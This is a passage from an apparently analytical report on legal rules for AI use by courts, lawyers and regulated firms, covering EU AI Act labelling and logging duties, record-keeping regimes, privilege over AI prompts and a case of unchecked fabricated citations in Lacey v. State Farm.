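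It is less clear who would have to add the label. The consultancy used the AI, but the ministry published the text and may not have known that. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes the duty as falling on "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system in their work. That points to the consultancy, which does not control the ministry's website. The contract should therefore require the consultancy to tell the ministry about any AI use and say who will review the text.

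The outcome would probably depend on the exception. A partner at the consultancy would have read the review before sending it, and the ministry would be responsible for publishing it. If any reading by a person counts as human review, the document needs no label, even though its footnotes still cite the invented book.

The draft guidelines interpreted the exception narrowly, and Ropes & Gray describe what it requires as "genuine human review". A strict version of that standard would require a reviewer who checks the facts and sources and has the power to change the text. A reference to a nonexistent book would then be good but not conclusive evidence that no such review took place, since a careful reviewer can miss one false reference among a hundred.

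On this strict reading, the rule is quite sensible. Publishers must either have someone check the text or tell readers that nobody did, and most would rather have it checked. But this incentive works only if authorities ask for proof, so a publisher relying on the exception should keep a dated record of who reviewed what. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a consultancy might face a fine that the ministry would not.

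Most regulatory filings fall outside Article 50(4), because companies send them to persuade an official and do not publish them to inform the public. The same is true of a consultancy report that the client keeps private, even if a minister relies on it.

### How courts govern their own use

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in England on 9 October 2026, says that AI will support judicial decisions and not replace them, subject to strict safeguards and testing. It guides the senior judges and officials who choose, test and introduce AI tools for the courts. Separate guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research they cannot verify. It does not generally require them to disclose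 the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

California's Rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires every court in the state that allows generative AI to have a written policy on its use. The policy must bar staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check the output. Staff must disclose AI use when a document for the public consists entirely of AI output. The rule also covers judges' administrative work, but not their decisions in cases. For those, a separate standard advises judges to verify AI material and to consider whether to tell the public about it.

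The US federal courts adopted interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. It warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, tells users to verify its output, and leaves individual courts to set their own policies.

Judges have weaker duties to disclose AI use than some courts impose on lawyers. A lawyer in the Northern District of Texas must disclose on the first page of a brief that she used generative AI to prepare it, while an English judge who uses generative AI to summarise a brief need not say so. The difference is partly justified, because judges must give reasons, which both sides read and a higher court can correct. But an appeal costs money, and a self-represented litigant may not know how to check a ruling's citations.

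California's disclosure threshold is also high. A clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-generated notice no longer has to disclose anything, and a partly AI-drafted order like Wingate's would not have needed a label even if the rule had applied. The duty to check the output would have mattered more in both of the withdrawn rulings. A judge could go further with little extra work by having a clerk open every cited case before the ruling goes out and by telling the parties about AI use if they ask.

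## Record-keeping: what existing law requires to be kept

A judge can tell the parties how AI contributed to a ruling only if someone kept a record, and the parties may not ask until months later. Few rules require courts or law firms to keep such records. Stockbrokers, drug makers and auditors have had detailed record-keeping rules for decades, and the EU's AI Act now adds duties to log what some AI systems do. The older rules don't mention generative AI, so how far they cover prompts and drafts is open to interpretation.

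### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The rest are intended for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out record-keeping duties for high-risk AI systems in three articles. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*) puts the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection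 law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is a short time to keep logs of legal work. In Payne's case, about six months passed between the judge's order and the justices' demand for an explanation, and the prosecutor had written her draft before the order. If the drafting software had kept its log for only six months, the log would probably have been gone by the time the justices asked. A court that takes "appropriate" seriously would keep logs at least until nobody can appeal.

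The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists purposes for logging, such as spotting risky situations and monitoring the system after its sale. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A similar entry for a drafting tool would show who had checked the citations, but the Act doesn't require one.

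### Why a judge's tool may be high-risk and a lawyer's usually isn't

Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), lawyers and parties do not act on a court's behalf, so the software they use to prepare court papers falls outside this heading. The draft classifies other tools by how close they come to the judge's reasoning.

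| Tool | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's brief-drafting software | Not high-risk under this heading | The lawyer does not act for the court |
| Software that drafts judgments | High-risk | It interprets the law and applies it to the facts |
| Software that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents | High-risk | It influences the decision |
| Keyword search of past decisions | Not high-risk | It only finds documents |
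| Software that polishes a judgment the judge has written | Exempt | It improves work that a person has completed |
| Analysis tool built for court-appointed experts | Possibly high-risk | The expert may be working under the court's mandate |

A judgment-drafting tool remains in the high-risk class even if a person reviews its output. It is unclear whether prosecutors count as a judicial authority. The draft cites an EU ruling that prosecutors open to influence from the executive could not issue European arrest warrants as a judicial authority, which suggests that independent prosecutors might count as one.

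The distinction between lawyers and judges makes sense for briefs, since a brief only argues for a result and the other side can answer it, but it works badly for proposed orders. If a European court adopted an order that a lawyer had drafted with AI, as the Georgia court did, software outside the high-risk class would have written the ruling.

Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT and Judge Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, both general-purpose tools. In a European court, the logging duties might not apply to such use, because neither company sells its chatbot as software for writing judgments. Under Article 25 of the Act, a court can become the provider if it gives a general-purpose tool a high-risk purpose, but an intern breaking chambers policy probably would not trigger that.

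The consultation on the draft of these guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

The duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus became law as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those for judges, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

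Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logging duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that installs a judgment-drafting tool in mid-2027 and never changes it significantly could be free of the logging duties until August 2030.

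### Stockbrokers and investment advisers

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to keep copies of the communications they send and receive relating to their "business as such", including internal ones, for at least three years. Since 2023, firms have been able to either store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or keep a complete time-stamped audit trail that allows the original to be recreated after any change.

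Investment advisers follow Rule 204-2, which covers a narrower set of written communications, such as those about recommendations and orders. They must keep required records for at least five years, with the first two years' worth readily accessible, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026). Some may now keep client data longer to feed it to AI systems.

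From 2022 the SEC penalised firms for breaking these rules when their staff discussed business by text message and WhatsApp without keeping the messages. A group of cases in January 2025 brought penalties of $600,000 to $12 million, and Choe and Patrone (2026) report no similar SEC cases since.

If a broker has an AI assistant draft an email to a client about a bond fund, then edits and sends it, the sent email is a record no matter who wrote it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, says in its advertising guidance that firms are responsible for what they send out even when AI wrote it, according to the blog of Archive Intel, a vendor.

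Nobody has settled whether prompts and rejected drafts are also records. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* presents the argument that a prompt is not a record because it resembles a query typed into a research database, which firms don't have to keep as a communication. It adds that a prompt about how to word an internal procedure may have nothing to do with the firm's "business as such". But Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, notes that a prompt can also resemble a message to a colleague, which firms must keep.

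The comparison with a colleague gets stronger as the software does more. Saurack reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with login credentials, nicknames and human managers. If a manager emails a junior employee asking them to prepare a client's paperwork, the firm keeps the email. There seems to be little reason to let the firm delete the same instruction when it goes to an AI agent. Asking the software to explain a tax term looks much more like a search.

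FINRA has commented on AI logs without requiring them. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI. *GenAI*, a section of the oversight report FINRA published in December 2025, says that monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting" and mentions tracking which model version a firm used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) calls this section significantly more specific than the previous year's.

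FINRA's wording better fits Archive Intel's view that the sentence about logs does not create a new record-keeping duty. Archive Intel reasons that the sentence is about how firms oversee their own AI systems and appears in a list of practices they may want to consider. Many commentators have nonetheless treated it as a new duty.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is similar. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that AI agents may be hard to audit, and suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

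Industry groups want the SEC to require firms to keep fewer records. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, has asked it to limit the rules to formal, client-facing messages of business substance, according to Gibson Dunn. Two associations of funds and advisers made a similar request about the advisers' rule in a May 2026 letter to the SEC, calling the rule ill-suited to current technology, according to Edwards's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks For Investment Advisers* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or drop the phrase "business as such".

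If the SEC adopted SIFMA's version, most prompts would fall outside the rule. For now, Saurack advises brokers to treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. Firms also create some records without deciding to. Compliance experts in InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026) warn that software that takes notes in client meetings creates business records, and that its automatic email summaries are client communications.

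### Drug makers

The main US rule on electronic records in the drug industry is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as the manufacturing record for each batch of a drug. Companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that note the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry. If a technician corrects a reading from 4.9 to 5.1, the 4.9 must stay visible. Companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself, usually until a year after the drug's expiry date for a batch record, and must show it to inspectors.

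In 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. The underlying rules still apply, including any that require staff to record when they did something.

Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Lawyers' signatures carry no such label. The two local lawyers in *Withers* signed briefs they had not read, and their signatures looked the same as those of lawyers who had checked every case.

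An audit trail of this kind shows who entered the text but not where it came from. If a technician pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, the trail records that the technician's account added it and when. An AI agent's entries would be easier to identify if the agent had its own login.

In July 2025 the European Commission published for comment a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, to its guide on good manufacturing practice for medicines. For uses with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use large language models for these uses. In less critical uses, qualified staff would have to make sure the outputs are suitable.

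Draft Annex 22 also covers companies that test a model less thoroughly because a person will review its output. It would require them to keep records of that review, which may have to cover every output. Lawyers often take the same shortcut, and under the same rule a law firm would have to record who reviewed each AI draft.

### The experienced auditor

Auditors have the most demanding duty to document their own work. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers from its audits of the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard AS 1215, the file for an audit must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to do two things:

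1. understand the procedures the team carried out, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it reached
2. determine who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when.

This outsider is not a layperson. The standard assumes someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

If an audit team inspected documents, the audit file should identify which ones. Firms must keep the file for seven years. They must also assemble the final version soon after the audit report, and a 2024 amendment shortens the deadline from 45 days to 14. After that, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a paper must record the date, their name and the reason. If the file contains no trace of a procedure, the firm needs other persuasive evidence that it took place, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

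Howe's explanation in *Farris* would fail this test because it did not name the person who ran the software, and Hersh's in *Fletcher* would fail because it described no steps.

AS 1215 does not mention prompts, and whether it covers them depends on what the AI did. Suppose an auditor has a model search 500 leases for renewal clauses and relies on the results. An outsider could hardly understand that procedure without knowing what the auditor asked, which tool the auditor used and how the results were tested. If the auditor only used the model to shorten a memo, the outsider can probably follow the work without knowing about it. Asking whether an outsider needs a record to understand the work seems a better way to decide what to keep than defining AI, because it excludes small uses without a special exemption.

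Well-kept files can still contain false information. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million over false audit reports and a cover-up in which staff altered documents. But inspectors can use the rule against late, undated additions to catch such alterations.

### Law firms

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.15 requires lawyers to keep complete records of a client's money for five years after they stop representing the client. Another rule requires lawyers to hand over the papers to which a departing client is entitled. Neither rule requires lawyers to record how they researched or drafted a brief.

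The file a client can demand may not show much about how a document was drafted. In Formal Opinion 471 (2015), the ABA's ethics committee said that lawyers usually need not give clients drafts of court papers or internal research memos. Many states give clients more, and in those states a client might be entitled to any AI prompts in the file. But even a right to the whole file does not require a firm to save prompts that the software deletes.

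One exception is the Alabama bar's list of what to record about AI use, which nearly meets the second half of the auditors' test but is advisory. Another is New South Wales, where binding rules require experts who get permission to use AI to record their prompts, though these rules cover expert reports and not lawyers' briefs.

Lawyers have somewhat less reason than auditors to document their work, because a judge can look up the cases cited in a brief, while an investor can't see the books behind an audit opinion. But the brief doesn't show other things a judge or client may want to know, such as whether the lawyer read the cases before signing, or whether a staff member put confidential papers into a public chatbot.

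### Standards for AI logs

Standards bodies are trying to agree on what an AI log should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on AI system logging, went to national bodies for comment and a vote in 2025. The draft describes what logging features a system needs and how to structure the information about each event. Another draft, the European prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

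These drafts matter for the AI Act because a provider that follows a European standard officially cited under the Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards are late, and lawmakers gave that as one reason for the Digital Omnibus.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for how organisations manage AI. Organisations that adopt it must decide when their AI systems should log events, and must log them at least while the systems are in use. The contents of the log are left largely to the organisation. Even a finished logging standard would mainly cover what the software did. A log might show that the software opened *Hamm v. State* at 10:14, but not whether a lawyer then read page 795.

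### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Form | Does it reach prompts and drafts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems keep the logs they control | Six months | Automatic event log | Possibly for judges' tools, usually not for lawyers' |
| SEC Rule 17a-4; in force | Brokers keep business communications | Three years for most | Unalterable storage, or a time-stamped audit trail | Unsettled |
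| SEC Rule 204-2; in force | Advisers keep specified records and communications | Five years | First two years' worth readily accessible | Unsettled |
| 21 CFR Part 11; in force, with limited enforcement of audit trails | Drug makers keep electronic records that FDA rules require | As long as the record itself | Secure, time-stamped audit trail | Only if the prompt or draft is itself a required record |
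| EU Annex 22; draft of July 2025 | Drug makers keep tests of models and records of human review | Not specific to AI | Review under a written procedure | Outputs that staff review, in some uses |
| PCAOB AS 1215; in force | Auditors keep evidence of their procedures and conclusions | Seven years | A file that an experienced outsider can follow | Yes, where an outsider needs them to follow the work |
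| US law firms | Lawyers keep records of clients' money and a client file | Five years for money records; varies for files | Mostly unspecified | Mostly no rule |

The AI Act covers what the software did, and Part 11 covers who changed a record. Only AS 1215 clearly requires a record of both the work and the name of the person who reviewed it, and it doesn't apply to lawyers. Under AS 1215, an auditor who says she inspected 40 invoices should have a file that identifies them. A Florida lawyer who certifies 40 citations has to sign the brief, but no rule requires her to note which cases she opened.

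## Privilege: when prompts and logs can be demanded

If a lawyer notes which cases she opened, her opponent may ask to see that record. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Two doctrines limit what each side can get.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If a shop owner emails her lawyer that she knew a stair was loose before a customer fell on it, the customer can't obtain the email. Work-product protection covers material that a party or lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, such as the lawyer's memo on which of the owner's witnesses will do badly under questioning. A judge may order a side to hand over factual work product, such as measurements of the stair, if the opponent badly needs it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere.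 Judges almost never order lawyers to reveal their opinions.

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are lost in different ways. A client who forwards a privileged email to a friend usually loses the privilege. Work product normally stays protected unless it reaches the opponent or is likely to. It therefore matters whether typing something into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to someone else.

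The log of an AI-assisted brief may show that a lawyer checked every citation, but it may also reveal client facts and legal strategy, as in the prompt "our client received the notice on 3 March, so find a way around the deadline". A lawyer who thinks the other side may read the log may tell the software less than it needs, or stop keeping logs.

### Lawyers' own prompts

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing for copyright infringement attached to their complaint some ChatGPT prompts and outputs that supported their claims. OpenAI asked for the authors' account settings and the prompts that had not produced the results they wanted. In June 2024, after OpenAI argued that the authors had waived protection by revealing their preferred results, a magistrate judge ordered them to hand over both, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking*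 (2024).

In August, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled the magistrate judge, who had treated the material as closer to bare facts. She found that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT", as Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) reports. That made them opinion work product, so OpenAI had to meet a higher standard to show waiver, which it failed to do. The law firm Dechert also cites a May 2025 ruling in *Concord v. Anthropic* as support that prompts and AI settings can be a lawyer's work product.

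The reasoning fits prompts a lawyer writes to probe an opponent's software while building a case, but it fits less well with a prompt such as "check that each of these cases exists", which reveals no theory of the case. A judge could reasonably treat that prompt and its results as facts.

### Clients who ask a chatbot

On 10 February 2026, two judges reached opposite results on AI use by people who were not lawyers.

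Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not suggested it. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) gave the government access to them in *United States v. Heppner*.

Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, since Claude disclaims giving it. Rakoff called the third reason a closer call, and it is the weakest, because a company's disclaimer does not show what its user wanted. He added that if the lawyers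 had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged, and Heppner also lost the privilege in any legal advice he had typed in. Rakoff denied work-product protection because the lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing her former employer for discrimination when the company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied the request. He wrote that it came too late, had little or no relevance, and in any case sought Warner's work product. She had not waived protection by using ChatGPT, since AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had not shown anything to an adversary. He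 also let the company withhold its two internal investigation reports, after reading them privately and finding that both privilege and work product protected them.

| Ruling | Who wrote the prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay* (California, August 2024) | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Protected as opinion |
| *Heppner* (New York, February 2026) | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Not protected |
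| *Warner* (Michigan, February 2026) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March 2026) | A party without a lawyer | Protected, except for the tool's name |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas state court, 2026) | A non-lawyer | No automatic waiver |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* (Connecticut, November 2026) | A testifying expert's team | Must be disclosed |

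*Heppner* and *Warner* differ partly because a person without a lawyer does the lawyer's job herself, and partly because they rest on different ideas of what work product protects. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", as Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* points out, so its wording includes a party's own notes. Rakoff relied on appeal rulings in his circuit that stress protecting lawyers' thinking. The criminal rules also protect a defendant's own papers, but only in discovery, and the FBI had seized Heppner's with a warrant. The harder case is a civil plaintiff who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone. Patti would probably protect her chats, but Rakoff probably would not.

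The terms of service mattered for Heppner's privilege claim, but Patti did not need to examine OpenAI's terms, because work product stays protected when it is disclosed to someone who isn't an adversary. A business contract that forbids training on the user's data or disclosing it would address Rakoff's concern about confidentiality but not his objection that Claude is not a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore warns that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers oversee any such use.

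Whether a chatbot is more like a word processor or a person is still disputed. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends *Heppner* and favours the comparison to a person. A chatbot does respond to its user, but so does a search engine. For waiver, it seems more useful to ask who else can read the text, which depends on the provider's terms and practices.

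Later rulings have mostly supported Warner's position. In *Tate Group*, Judge Dorfman privately read ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld, and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily gives up protection by sharing information with ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026)). In June 2026, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, which she considered legal research and litigation work product (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). In *Morgan*, the magistrate judge protected a self-represented party's AI use but not the identity of the tool (Kirkland & Ellis (2026)). Under that approach, a court rule requiring filers to name their software does not conflict with work-product protection, but a rule requiring them to disclose their prompts might.

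### Experts

Experts who testify have less protection, because the other side must be able to test their opinions. The Conservation Law Foundation is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve"; her research assistant had filtered documents for her with GPT-4o. The foundation told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

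In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such federal order for an expert. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation objected that the order demanded material that does not exist. Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he added a new ground: federal rules require an expert's report to disclose the "basis" for her opinions, which includes prompts that determine which documents she reads. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

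The ruling seems right. If a prompt asks only for documents showing that a company knew of a danger, the expert may never see those showing what the company did about it, and her report won't reveal the gap. Without the prompts, the side that hired her can't easily show that the search was fair, so a missing log is a greater risk to her team than a complete one.

### Logs that providers keep

A deleted chat may still exist because of a litigation hold, which is an instruction to keep material for a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and asked the court to make it keep ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep all of them, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement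 Litigation*, noted that OpenAI had still not said it would do so, and ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. He accepted the inference that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

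OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected customers on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who use its API. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers. It also did not affect developers whose contracts provide for zero data retention, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or outputs.

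The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's obligation to preserve newly deleted logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to listed website domains. If an American lawyer on a Plus plan pasted in a client's statement in June 2025 and deleted it that evening, OpenAI still had a copy after the order ended. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access such data.

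The publishers also obtained a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, which Stein approved in January 2026. The court relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties use the logs (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). If the sample was drawn at random from 20 billion logs, each log had a one-in-a-thousand chance of inclusion, and a user with 500 logs had about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) that at least one was included. Even with names removed, an unusual dispute may identify the client.

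### The argument against keeping logs

Some lawyers would rather not create such records at all, because a detailed log contains sensitive material, including ideas its author later rejected. A lawyer who asks a model for the worst reading of her client's email is doing her job, but the prompt looks bad on its own. AI transcripts of board meetings raise a similar problem. In August 2026, a Delaware court dealt with official minutes and AI transcripts of the same meetings, and Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) warns that such a transcript is in effect an alternate record.

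This is a good reason to separate check results from prompts. An entry recording that a named lawyer opened *Hamm v. State* and read page 795 reveals very little if the filed brief already cites the case, but a list of every case she looked at and rejected reveals more because it shows the course of her research.

The next premise is that opponents can get the log. Based on the rulings so far, they are likely to get an expert's log, could get one from a client acting alone, and are unlikely to get a lawyer's. But few of these rulings bind other judges, so a cautious lawyer can't be sure a log will stay private. Protective orders, which restrict who may see documents and what they may do with them, help only partly, because the opposing lawyers still read the material and can't forget it. Inspection by the judge alone, as in *Warner* and *Tate Group*, avoids that problem. It is practical for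 31 documents, but a judge wouldn't have time to read a year of an AI agent's logs.

The next step in the argument is that lawyers will become less candid or avoid logged tools. Some probably would, although lawyers have put strategy into emails and memos for decades under the same protections. A lawyer who uses a personal account to evade her firm's logging is worse off because, as the OpenAI order showed, the provider may keep the text anyway, under weaker terms.

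The last premise, that a lawyer loses little by having no log, is the least convincing. Judges may conclude, as they did with Heather Hersh, that a lawyer who can't describe her checks made none. Logs can also establish what software did with an opponent's files. In October 2025, the court in *Warner* barred the parties from uploading confidential documents to any AI platform (Berman, 2025, *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*). The protective order in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a Kansas trademark case, instead required written assurances about security, access and deletion before anyone submitted such files to AI.

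Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without providing those assurances. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge ruled in December 2026 that giving the program access counted as submitting the files. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. A log of the files it opened would show whether it had read anything else.

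Once a party expects a lawsuit in which its logs would matter, destroying them can bring penalties under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The argument for deletion justifies deleting prompts on a fixed schedule before any dispute arises, but it doesn't justify having no record of the checks.

### Using the log as a defence

Suppose a judge orders a lawyer to explain an invented case in her brief, and the lawyer produces log entries showing that she opened 39 of the 40 decisions she cited. The opponent then asks for the rest of the log. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who intentionally discloses protected material in a federal case also waives protection for undisclosed material on the same subject that "ought in fairness" to be considered with it. The rule keeps parties from disclosing only the material that helps them.

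None of the rulings above involved a lawyer resisting sanctions, but *Tremblay* suggests which parts of the log a judge might order disclosed. Judge Martínez-Olguín, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024), distinguished waiver of factual work product, which extends to the subject matter of what a party reveals, from waiver of opinions. The lawyer would probably have to hand over the remaining check entries for that brief but could resist handing over prompts about strategy. The lawyer's position would be weaker if she relied on a prompt itself, such as an instruction to use only real cases. The judge would then have good reason to look at the rest of that conversation, including any software warning the lawyer ignored.

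Her interests may also conflict with her client's. Ethics rules let a lawyer reveal client confidences as far as reasonably necessary to defend herself, but revealing the prompt about the notice of 3 March could lose the client the case. Before producing anything, she should tell the client, who may need separate advice, and ask the judge to inspect the log privately. A federal judge can also order under Rule 502(d) that the disclosure does not waive privilege or work-product protection, though the opponent will still have read whatever she hands over.

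## The audit trail: what it should record

A lawyer who relies on her log to defend a brief needs it to answer the questions a judge will ask:

1. Which passages came from a tool?
2. What source does each claim rest on?
3. Who checked that source?
4. When did they check it?
5. Which copy did they use?

Memory is a poor substitute, even after a few days, as one California case shows.

### How two firms lost track of an outline

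In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a federal case in Los Angeles, Jacquelyn Lacey accused her insurer of handling a claim in bad faith. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented her. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to settle disputes over which documents the insurer could withhold. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for a short brief on whether he should inspect some of them privately.

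Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial scheduled for 14 April, the day the brief was due. He made notes with the help of CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool. On 9 April he emailed an outline containing case citations to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates, and he sent it again the next day. He didn't mention where the citations came from.

Vahedy drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline. He used to work at Ellis George and assumed someone there had checked them. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief would check them. Keech commented on a draft and assumed the citations would be checked before filing. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they completed training on them. Neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, so they had no reason to suspect their own software.

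About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The false authorities persuaded Wilner, or at least interested him, until he looked them up. He could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. That evening they filed a new version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. In the covering email, Vahedy described the two as "inadvertently included". In May Wilner struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

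On 18 April, nine days after sending the outline, Copeland swore a statement about what had happened. He could not tell whether he had miscopied something or a tool had given him false information, and he did not match any of the bad citations to a particular tool. Although he had done the research himself, he could no longer answer the first question on the list.

A note beside the citations in the outline saying that nobody had yet checked them against the source would probably have prevented this. Vahedy had checked his own cases, so he would very likely have checked these too. Naming the tools might have helped less, because a colleague might have relied on CoCounsel and Westlaw's tool, which come from a trusted legal publisher. A record of checking also covers citations that a person copied incorrectly.

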